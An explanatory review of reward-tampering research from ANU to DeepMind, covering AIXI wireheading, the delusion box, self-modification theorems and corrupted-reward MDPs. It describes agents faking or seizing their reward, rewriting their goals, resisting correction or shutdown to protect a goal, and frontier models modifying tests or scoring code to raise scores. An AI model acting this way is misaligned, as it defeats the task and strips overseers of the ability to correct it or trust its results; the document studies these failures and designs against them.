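# Causal influence diagrams and reward-tampering research at DeepMind and its academic roots

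## What is reward tampering, and what is asked about the research on it?

Reward tampering is a safety problem in artificial intelligence (AI). It arises when an agent that learns by maximising a reward can influence the process that produces the reward, and so can collect more of it without doing what its designers wanted. Between 2016 and 2021, a small group of researchers worked out when an agent has an incentive to do this and how to design agents without that incentive. The work began at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra and continued at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The move also raises the historical question of whether universities would have produced the same results without it.

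### Reinforcement learning and its reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the agent picks an action in the current state of the world, moves to a new state and receives a number, the reward. Its objective is to maximize the sum of these rewards over the whole run, so a good agent will accept a low reward now to get higher ones later. A chess program, for example, might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and must learn which moves lead to wins.

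Researchers write this loop as a Markov decision process (MDP). At time t the agent is in state Sₜ and takes action Aₜ. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward function R assigns the reward Rₜ = R(Sₜ). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward up to the last time step. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses one toy example throughout, in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

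Textbooks place the reward function outside the agent, which may know exactly how the function works but cannot change it at will, because the function defines the task. This is usually true for a program that plays a simulated game. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains why it can fail for an agent that acts in the real world. Every task specification exists physically somewhere, as a program on a computer or as preferences in a person's head, and an agent that can act on the world can in principle change that program or those preferences.

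Once the reward process is part of the world, a single reward function no longer describes the situation. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives, from the intended reward, which is the number it would receive if reward tracked what the designers want. The program or mechanism that turns information about the world into the observed reward is the implemented reward function. Let Θₜ stand for the settings of that function at time t, and Θ* for the settings the designers intend. Then:

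- observed reward: Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
- intended reward: Rₜ* = R(Sₜ; Θ*)

Θ* stays fixed, but Θₜ has a time index because it can change, possibly through the agent's own actions.

### Tampering with the function, tampering with its inputs

Reward tampering is an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. Some influence is harmless, such as when a user watches the agent work and then corrects the reward function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish harmless from inappropriate influence using the conditions that designers rely on, often implicitly, for the implemented reward function to match the intended one, immediately or eventually. Typically, these conditions are that the agent does not alter the function's source code or interfere with the feedback that trains it. An agent that causes such a condition to fail commits reward-function tampering.

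One version of the grid world shows this. Two tiles hold the reward function's settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and each setting flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. A user occupies another tile, and when the agent visits it, the settings change to their intended values of −1 per rock and +1 per diamond. At the start the function wrongly rewards rocks, and the designers count on the agent to visit the user and receive the correction. An agent that maximises observed reward instead sets both tiles to +1 and pushes everything it can into the goal area. If one diamond and two rocks end up there, the observed reward is 1 + 2 = 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

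Input tampering leaves the reward function unchanged but falsifies the information it receives about the world. In the paper's example, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving. Here too, the definition has to allow for ordinary variation, such as a robot changing what its camera sees by turning its head. Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering when it takes the relation between task-relevant features of the world and the signals that reach the reward function outside the range the designers allowed for. Taping a picture of a diamond to the lens does this, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

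Both definitions depend on human intentions, which an MDP does not include. The two tiles represent a reward function only because somebody declares that they do. Someone who had a complete log of states, actions and rewards but did not know what the designers intended could not tell whether the agent had tampered.

### How tampering differs from gaming

An agent can also collect undeserved reward without interfering with the reward process, which researchers call gaming. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers wanted an agent to finish the race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The score counter worked as programmed, but the designers had rewarded the wrong behavior.

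Reward gaming and reward-function tampering call for different remedies. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue that a better reward model (a reward function learned from human feedback) would in principle solve gaming, though they consider success in practice a large open question. A better-written reward function offers no general protection against tampering, because once the agent has replaced the function, the old one can no longer penalise it.

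The boundary between gaming and tampering is less clear than the boat and the tiles suggest, and different works draw it in different places. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of simple test environments, gives as an example of gaming a tomato-watering agent that could earn the maximum reward by altering its own observations, which the 2021 definition counts as input tampering. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a plain-language account of the research by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, defines tampering as the agent actively changing the reward function. The 2021 paper also includes tampering with the function's inputs, though it acknowledges that this is a kind of gaming in which the function receives false information. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a study of language models by Anthropic, another AI company, treats tampering as an extreme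 form of gaming and compares it to an employee hacking the payroll system to add a zero to a salary. Determining whether two groups solved the same problem therefore requires checking how each defined tampering.

Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that RL agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but that statement is now out of date. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes leading models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds that the methods have grown more sophisticated as models have become more capable.

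### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent has reason to bring about because it leads to more reward. Everitt and colleagues require that the agent be able to cause the event and that the event increase the agent's observed reward. Flipping a settings tile in the grid world can meet both conditions. If the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, flipping a tile could not increase the observed reward, so it would not be an instrumental goal.

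"Goal" and "reason" here describe the agent's objective and its situation, and imply nothing about its psychology. An agent can have an instrumental goal in this sense but never act on it because it is not capable enough to find a way.

The idea comes from a wider argument about advanced AI. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveys work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that equal or exceed human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. It lists instrumental goals that agents with very different final aims would tend to share, including improving themselves, acquiring resources, and preserving themselves and their current goals. An agent that protects its current reward function will not rewrite it to get reward more easily, but it may also resist designers who want to correct a mistake in it. In the grid world, such an agent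 would avoid the user and keep collecting rocks.

An alternative to removing an agent's motive to tamper is to isolate or encrypt the reward function. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. If the agent gains nothing from tampering, its skill at tampering matters much less. To prove mathematically that a design removes the motive, the group first used tools from the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that learns to act in any computable environment. It later used causal influence diagrams, graphs that show which variables an agent can affect on the way to its reward.

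### Two institutions and three possible answers

The Australian parliament founded ANU in 1946, partly out of concern that the country's best researchers would leave to work elsewhere, according to The Canberra Times' *Degrees of change*. Marcus Hutter, who founded the theory of AIXI, did much of his research there. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* lists him as a senior researcher at DeepMind and an honorary professor at ANU. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and according to Quartz's *What is Google DeepMind*, it kept significant independence until it merged with another Google laboratory in 2023. The 2021 paper lists both DeepMind and ANU for Tom Everitt and Hutter, and only DeepMind for their co-authors Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, so its title page does not show which institution deserves the credit.

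One possible answer is that DeepMind made the work happen sooner. If so, comparable results should have appeared later elsewhere, or not at all.

Another is redirection, in which DeepMind changed what the researchers worked on or how they did it. Evidence of this would be a change of subject or method that traces to DeepMind colleagues. A change alone would be weak evidence, because university researchers change subject too. The 2018 survey gives a rough baseline. Its safety agenda for ANU, inferred from recent ANU publications, covers corrupted rewards and data, corrigibility (whether an agent accepts correction), self-modification and decision theory. DeepMind's list in the same chart also includes self-modification, along with topics not on ANU's list, such as interruptibility, reward gaming, negative side effects and safe exploration.

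Or DeepMind may only have housed the research, employing people who would have done it elsewhere. In that case, the central ideas should predate the researchers' move to DeepMind, and outsiders should have kept pace. Everitt and colleagues say that most of their design principles had appeared in earlier literature, and claim as their own contribution the exact assumptions under which each principle removes a specific instrumental goal. The principles' early dates suggest that DeepMind only housed the research if the principles are the main achievement, but a reader who gives more weight to the assumptions still has to ask where those came from. The answer may also differ between parts of the work. DeepMind might have housed the theory and redirected the experiments, for example.

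### Why credit depends on what would have happened otherwise

If a university group would have proved the same theorem in the same year, DeepMind's name on the paper shows little more than who employed the researchers. Public funders of research face this difficulty all the time. Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024), written for Britain's public research funder, measures impact against what would have happened without the intervention. Evaluators can't observe that, so they must estimate it. A randomised trial is the best method in theory, but a targeted search found only one in the evaluation of research and innovation, and sometimes there is no clear control group.

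Economists call the difference that support makes "additionality", and their categories are close to the answers above. Falk (2004), in *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D-Subsidies*, uses "acceleration additionality" for cases where support speeds a project up and "project additionality" for cases where the project would not have happened without it. The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* offers a counterpart to redirection when it urges evaluators to ask how funding changes the way firms do research, as well as how much they do.

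Falk could also compare what firms thought they would have done without funding with what rejected firms did. An Austrian fund that subsidised company research surveyed its applicants. Among firms it had never turned down, 15 per cent said that they would have carried out their project unchanged without the money. Among firms it had turned down, 22 per cent had done so. Firms also underestimated delay. Of those that expected to go ahead with a revised project, 51 per cent thought it would take longer, while 61 per cent of the rejected firms that did go ahead said it had. Rejected firms may differ from successful ones in other ways, but the comparison is still a reason to be cautious about what any researcher says would have happened had they stayed in Canberra.

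Statistics will not help much with only a handful of researchers and a few papers. The closest thing to a control group is the people outside DeepMind who worked on the same problems in the same years, but they could read DeepMind's papers. Quick results elsewhere may therefore be partly due to DeepMind, which would make it look more likely than it is that DeepMind housed the research without speeding it up. Some outside researchers may also have dropped a problem once DeepMind had published on it, in which case the lack of a result elsewhere would make DeepMind's acceleration of the research look greater than it was.

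## What had universal-AI research proved about agents that can change their own goals?

By 2016, researchers at ANU had proved that an agent able to rewrite its own goal has no reason to make a harmful rewrite if it foresees how the rewrite would change its later behaviour and judges that behaviour by its current goal. The proof is part of universal AI, the mathematical theory that Hutter built around the ideal agent AIXI. Much of the groundwork came from researchers in Switzerland, France and the United States, so the academic roots of reward-tampering research are only partly at ANU.

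### AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser

AIXI is a formula for choosing actions. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action a, and the environment returns an observation o, which includes a reward r between 0 and 1. The record of everything so far is the history h. AIXI assumes that the environment behaves like some computer program q, but does not know which one. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper from 2011, give a recursive version of the formula. Slightly simplified, it reads:

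- ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over all programs q that reproduce h
- V(ha) = Σₒ ξ(o | ha) · V(hao)
- V(h) = r(h) + maxₐ V(ha)

After history h, AIXI takes the action a with the highest V(ha).

The first line contains the agent's beliefs. A program q, with a length of |q| bits, reproduces h if it outputs the recorded observations when given the recorded actions. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. AIXI learns because programs that predict a wrong observation drop out of the sum.

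The second line gives the value of an action as an average over the observations that might follow, each weighted by ξ(o | ha), the probability that the surviving programs together assign to it. The third line gives the value of a history as the reward that has just arrived, r(h), plus the value of the best next action. The second and third lines refer to each other, so computing them requires going through every possible future up to a fixed number of steps ahead.

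Nobody can run this calculation, because it needs unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau still use it because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, and that guarantee helps in studying the limits of agents that people can build. If AIXI does something its designers did not want, the cause is what it maximises, and a more intelligent agent would have the same problem.

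AIXI's formula is flawed because its only term for success is r, a number in the agent's input, and no term stands for the state of the world that the designers care about. Some of the programs AIXI considers describe worlds in which the right actions give it control of the reward signal. Once the evidence favours such a program, taking control has the highest value. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, calls taking control the most rational thing a reward maximiser can do, "almost by definition". Researchers call this behaviour wireheading. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) traces the name to rats that neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

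Several people noticed the problem early. Hibbard writes in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* that Hutter himself discussed agents that corrupt the source of their rewards. According to the discussion site LessWrong, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued before Ring and Orseau did that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* later took the conclusion as given, stating that AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it eventually hijacks its reward.

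AIXI can therefore interfere with the reward it receives, but it cannot change its own goal, because its actions cannot affect the formula, which is outside the environment. A real agent's goal is stored on a machine in the world. To study whether an agent would rewrite its goal, researchers had to add that possibility to the theory.

### Two arguments that agents protect their goals

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its goal. (The 2016 ANU paper on self-modification cites a 2007 version.) Schmidhuber worked at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano, Switzerland, and at the Technical University of Munich. His group had close ties to the people in this history. In his bibliography, he credits his own Swiss research grant for Hutter's 2001 paper on AIXI, and he thanks both Hutter and Shane Legg, later a founder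 of DeepMind, for comments.

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side, one that acts on the world and one that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards. The machine switches to a replacement program only when the search has found both the program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing the search, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better replacement is not worthwhile.

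The same test applies to the utility function, which the machine may replace only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber considers a rewrite that installs a bogus function with large rewards, and argues that the machine would reject it because the change brings no gain under the present function.

Stephen Omohundro, who ran the California company Self-Aware Systems, generalised the idea without mathematics in a 2008 paper. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent will try to keep its goal as it is and guard it against corruption by other agents, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still works towards it.

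Omohundro's argument that an intelligent agent won't give itself an easier goal depends on the agent judging a change by the goal it has before the change. An agent that aims only to receive a high reward might not reason that way. Ring and Orseau examined that kind of agent in 2011.

### The delusion box

Mark Ring worked at IDSIA and Laurent Orseau in Paris, at the university AgroParisTech and the agricultural research institute INRA. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action on the world with a small program that controls how the box changes observations before they reach the agent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

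A reward maximiser will program the box to report a reward of 1 for ever if it is sufficiently confident that the box exists and expects less than the maximum reward without using it. Ring and Orseau's argument compares the value of using the box with the value of not using it. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), because the agent could receive at most 1 if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better when P > 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is two thirds for an agent with an r̄ of 0.5, and about 0.91 for one with an r̄ of 0.9.

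Changing the agent's task did not generally help. An agent that had to reach a goal defined by its observations would have the box display success whenever that was quicker than reaching the goal. An agent that had to predict its observations would have the box produce a predictable sequence. Only an agent that sought knowledge would not use the box constantly, because the box could only return what the agent had put into it and would hide the rest of the world. This exception is little use to designers who want to choose the agent's task themselves.

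Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and do not claim to have fully proved all of them. They also say that a Gödel machine would still use the box. Its test protects the utility function from a bad replacement, but faking the reward leaves the function unchanged and increases the number it returns.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau work through a special case in which the only alternative to the original code is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action. The best reward maximiser with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact, because the box supplies full reward as long as the original code runs. The agent can also fake the reward while leaving its other observations accurate, which lets it see threats coming. An agent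 that has faked its reward may therefore still act vigorously to protect its code.

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, a companion paper by Orseau and Ring from the same year, looked at agents that rewrite their own code. It introduced a thought experiment that LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains. The agent is offered a larger reward than it could get any other way if it turns itself into something that can only repeat a default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts. If it was wrong about the offer, it gets very little and can no longer do anything about it.

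Daniel Dewey, then at the Singularity Institute in California, reached a similar conclusion about reward maximisers in 2011. In Hibbard's summary, they will alter their environments to obtain rewards whether or not they achieve what their designers intended. Dewey proposed value learning as an alternative, in which the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and updates the probability of each from what it observes.

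### Hibbard's proof and the gap in it

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center, responded to the delusion box by proposing that utility be computed from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its raw observations. In his Proposition 4, he states that such an agent will not rewrite its utility function in order to delude itself.

In Hibbard's set-up, a policy maps each history to an action and the policy that the agent will use next. The best policy, π*, chooses the action and next policy with the highest expected utility. Hibbard assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Under these assumptions, π* always chooses itself as the next policy, so the agent never modifies itself.

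He proves this by contradiction. Suppose that after some history another policy, π′, would be a strictly better successor than π*. Then π′ must do strictly better than π* after some next observation. But π* already picks the best available pair after every history, including that one, so no policy can do better than π* there.

The proof depends heavily on the third assumption. Hibbard defends it by asking why an agent would go to the effort of changing itself for no gain. Without it, keeping the current policy and replacing it could score equally well, and the proof would not determine which the agent would choose. The proposition therefore shows that one of the best policies leaves itself unchanged, though others that score equally well might not.

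### The 2016 model

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) closed that gap. The paper, by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, all at ANU, grew out of a MIRIx workshop. MIRIx workshops were run locally with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the new name of Dewey's Singularity Institute. Orseau and others commented on drafts.

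In their model, the agent's action at step t is a pair, aₜ = (xₜ, uₜ₊₁), where xₜ is an ordinary action on the world and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function that will guide the agent's next choice. The agent keeps its current goal by choosing uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. The environment then produces a percept, which is what the agent observes. A utility function gives each history a score from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which the score equals the latest reward.

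A second version of the model lets the agent choose its next policy directly. The two versions give almost the same results, because a new utility function affects behaviour by changing which policy is best.

The model exaggerates what a real agent could do, since it allows any rewrite at any time. This makes a positive result stronger, because if an agent with unlimited access to its own goal has no reason to change it, a less capable one will not have a reason either. Utility depends only on ordinary actions and percepts, so there is no penalty for self-modification, and an agent that leaves its goal alone does so because of what would happen after a change. Designers could add a penalty, but they would then have to separate harmful rewrites from useful ones, such as a change that makes the program run faster.

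The paper measures performance by u₁, the utility function the agent starts with, and assumes that u₁ correctly describes what the designers want.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues compare three rules by which an agent might value its options. Let hₖ be the record of ordinary actions and percepts up to step k. The value of an action at step t is then:

- hedonistic: E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ]
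- ignorant: E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ) ]
- realistic: E′[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ) ]

Each sum runs over all steps k from t onwards. E and E′ stand for predictions of the future made under different assumptions. Under E, the agent's present policy will choose all its later actions, even if the agent rewrites itself. Under E′, whichever policy a rewrite installs will choose them.

The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so it favours futures that it will rate highly when they arrive. The ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function but overlooks how a rewrite would change its behaviour. Designers who treat the agent as separate from its environment will typically build this kind. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts its later behaviour correctly.

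The paper summarises the differences in a table:

| Value function | Utility function used | Policy assumed | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Promotes it | Agent that cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | Indifferent | Self-damage |
| Realistic | Current | Future | Discourages it | Resists modification |

The hedonistic row has "either" under policy because the result for that agent holds with E or E′. The agent scores the future with the wrong function, so foresight does not help it.

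Everitt and colleagues say that Orseau and Ring had already discussed value functions equivalent to the realistic rule, as had Hibbard. What Everitt and colleagues added was a comparison with the two faulty rules and proofs of what each agent would do.

### The three theorems

Theorem 14 shows that the hedonistic agent acts optimally if it always chooses a utility function u′ that returns 1 whatever happens, regardless of what else it does in the world. Every score in the sum is then 1, so the total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No score can exceed 1, so no other policy can do better. With γ = 0.9, the total is 10, even if the agent does its actual task as badly as possible.

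By Theorem 15, the ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself. If two policies take the same ordinary actions and differ only in one rewrite, the agent values them equally and might pick either. The rewrite does not affect the score, because utility functions do not depend on rewrites. It does not affect the predicted actions either, because the agent assumes that its present policy will continue. The danger is that the agent might change itself by accident. A Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer has changed its future policy, and an ignorant planner would ignore that change when evaluating its plans.

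Theorem 16 shows that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good as the first policy's, judged by u₁. To see why, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. The model gives every percept a probability above zero, so the successor's expected score is strictly lower than the original policy's. An optimal agent will not choose it, so the next policy must also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after that.

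Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the realistic value is the expected score by u₁. It is less obvious that a long chain of successors, each free to design the next, never drifts from the original goal. The theorem also holds however the agent breaks ties, unlike Hibbard's. A realistic agent may still change itself, but only in ways that do no harm as measured by u₁. The guarantee covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a later policy might act badly in a situation that never arises.

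The theorems explain why Omohundro expected agents to protect their goals while others expected reward maximisers to subvert theirs. Omohundro's argument works for realistic agents, but fails for agents that do not foresee the effects of rewriting themselves and for agents that judge the future by whatever goals they will have then.

### The chess agent

The paper illustrates this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its initial utility function returns that reward. The designers expect the agent to look for good moves, but because of a bug in the interface, a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

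Some invented numbers can illustrate how the three agents would treat the bug. Suppose γ is 0.9, an agent that tries to win earns an average reward of 0.5 per step, and one that doesn't try to win earns 0.1. Suppose also that the rewrite doesn't use up a move, as in the formal model.

The hedonistic agent values honest play at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 and the rewrite at 10, so it submits the command. After that, it gains nothing from chess and only needs to keep anyone from restoring the old function. Everitt and colleagues write that, in the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving and could be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

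The ignorant agent gets 5 in both cases. It expects to keep playing good chess after the rewrite, so it has no reason to submit or avoid the command.

The realistic agent foresees that if it changed its utility function, its future self would stop trying. It would then expect 0.5 for the present step and 0.1 for each later step, a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Playing honestly is worth 5, so the agent leaves its utility function alone.

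### What the theorems leave open

The realistic chess agent has another way to cheat. Its utility function returns the reward that the chess program reports, and nothing in Theorem 16 stops the agent from altering the program so that it reports a win. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their 2016 theorem covers changes to the agent's own utility function but not to the percepts that go into it. This is a large gap for reward tampering. In the 2021 paper's terms, the chess program contains the implemented reward function, so altering it is reward-function tampering, and a realistic agent that values the reported reward has a reason to do it.

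The other problem Everitt and colleagues admit is that an agent that protects its goal would resist correction, because a correction to u₁ makes the future worse by the standard of u₁. They expect this but do not prove it. In their model, only the agent can change its utility function, so there are no designers for it to resist.

A similar problem arises when the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns. A realistic agent would prefer to change itself so that it no longer learns, because its later selves would then keep its present goal. It may also remove any built-in habit of exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the expected score in the short run. But an agent that explores too little can be stuck with a false picture of the world. The model assumes that the agent already knows what each rewrite would do, and the authors name learning about those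 effects as an important next step.

The later DeepMind work kept the distinction between realistic and ignorant agents but renamed them TI-considering and TI-ignoring. TI stands for time-inconsistency, a change in what an agent prefers from one step to the next.

### Treating the reward as evidence

In a companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) addressed faked rewards, which the theorems leave out. They proposed an agent that uses its reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. But they show that this change alone leaves the agent valuing every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does, because it can manufacture evidence for a goal that is easy to satisfy. In their example, a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it as +1. If the agent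 loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, it becomes certain that the second function is the true one. It values this outcome at 1 and avoiding the loss at 0.

Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent has two sets of beliefs about rewards. The first, B, predicts the reward it will actually receive in a state. The second, C, predicts the reward that the true utility function would give there, allowing for the agent's uncertainty about that function. The agent may take only actions that lead to states where B and C agree. A sensor rigged to report 1 normally breaks the agreement, because B then makes a reward of 1 almost certain and C does not. For the permitted actions, the value of an action a simplifies to

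V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over states s and utility functions u.

The received reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. In the chess example, a loss is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent tries to avoid losing.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor settings. The ordinary reward maximiser always went to a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. In most configurations of the simulation, the restricted agent could choose only states with an honest sensor. The theorem covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left its extension to a series of actions for later work. The designers must also supply starting beliefs about the true utility function that agree with B whenever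 the sensor is honest. Everitt and Hutter sketched how to derive these beliefs from a few states known to be free of tampering, but they had no robust general method.

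## What did the corrupted-reward papers of 2017 and 2018 add?

The 2016 work on faked rewards covered an agent that acts once. In 2017, Everitt and four co-authors extended the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning, proved that no agent can solve it in general, and found two partial remedies. A 2018 report by Everitt and Hutter used causal graphs to sort the ways a reward process can fail. This was a step towards the influence diagrams used in later DeepMind work.

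### A decision process with two rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, took an ordinary MDP and added a corruption function C. They called the result a corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP). In each state s, C turns the intended reward R*(s), which they call the true reward, into the observed reward:

R(s) = Cₛ(R*(s))

A state is corrupt if the observed reward there differs from the intended reward. The agent sees its current state and the observed reward, but never sees the intended reward function R* or the corruption function C. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. In the shower, C returns 1 whatever the intended reward is, but in other states it might leave the reward unchanged.

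Corruption in this sense is broader than tampering. It includes gaming, as in the boat race, and mistakes in inferring a person's wishes from their actions. A remedy proved for CRMDPs can therefore apply to several kinds of error. But the model treats the corruption function C as fixed. The robot can walk into the shower, but it can't change what the shower does to its reward. If an agent hijacks its reward channel, the model represents this as a move to a state that was already corrupt. Everitt and colleagues list a corruption function that the agent can influence, for example by building a delusion box, as an open question.

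They measure performance by regret, which is how much less intended reward an agent collects than the best policy for the world it is in. If G(π) is the expected total intended reward of policy π over t steps, then

regret of π = max G(π′) − G(π), with the maximum over all policies π′.

The agent does not know which world it is in, so the paper uses worst-case regret, the largest regret the agent could have in any world it considers possible. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an average regret of 1 per step is the worst possible.

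### Why no agent can solve the general problem

If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which a state with intended reward x has intended reward 1 − x instead. The mirror world's corruption function undoes this flip and then applies the original corruption function. The agent therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. If it collects intended reward G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.

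Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original world. The best total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the agent's regrets are:

- original world: M − G
- mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest proves the theorem.

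The robot therefore cannot tell from its observations whether the shower's reward is false and the reward for baking cakes genuine, or the other way round. Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption breaks any connection between observed and intended reward. They take it as a reason to state exactly how the two are connected.

### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

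They therefore add two assumptions. The first limits corruption. It assumes that designers can guarantee that some states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The second makes the environment easy. It assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that at least half of the risky states have an intended reward of at least 1/2.

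They then test two Bayesian agents, which assign probabilities to the possible worlds and update them as evidence arrives. One maximises observed reward, while the other uses observed reward only as evidence about the intended reward and maximises the intended reward it expects, much as Everitt and Hutter had proposed in 2016. Even under both assumptions, for some sets of possible worlds each agent's average regret approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that limit is 0.99.

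Suppose, for example, that an agent observes rewards of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in four risky states, A, B, C and D, and settles on D. The same observations fit a world in which A and D are corrupt, with an intended reward of 1 in A and 0.25 in D. In that world the agent stays in D forever and loses 0.75 per step. An agent that treats reward as evidence might settle on a different state, but a similar swap would make it lose reward there too, because it has no data for identifying the corrupt states.

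The theorem concerns the worst case, so an agent whose guess is right may still do well. It also requires the evidence-using agent's beliefs to single out one state as the best in some possible world, though almost all starting beliefs meet this condition. The theorem doesn't contradict the 2016 result that a restricted agent gains nothing by faking its reward, because an agent with no motive to fake rewards can still learn the wrong goal from rewards that are already false.

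### Checking one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the agent has no other evidence against it, and better reasoning can't fix this. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot how much reward standing in the shower should earn.

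The smallest example in these papers has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The intended rewards could then be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), because either observation might be false. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives information about both states' rewards in each state. If it receives (0, 1) both times, the intended rewards must be (0, 1), since any other pair would require both states to be corrupt.

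The agent can learn every intended reward in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q reports are false, so the majority is right. Under these conditions, the evidence-using agent that failed before succeeds, and its average regret falls to zero over time.

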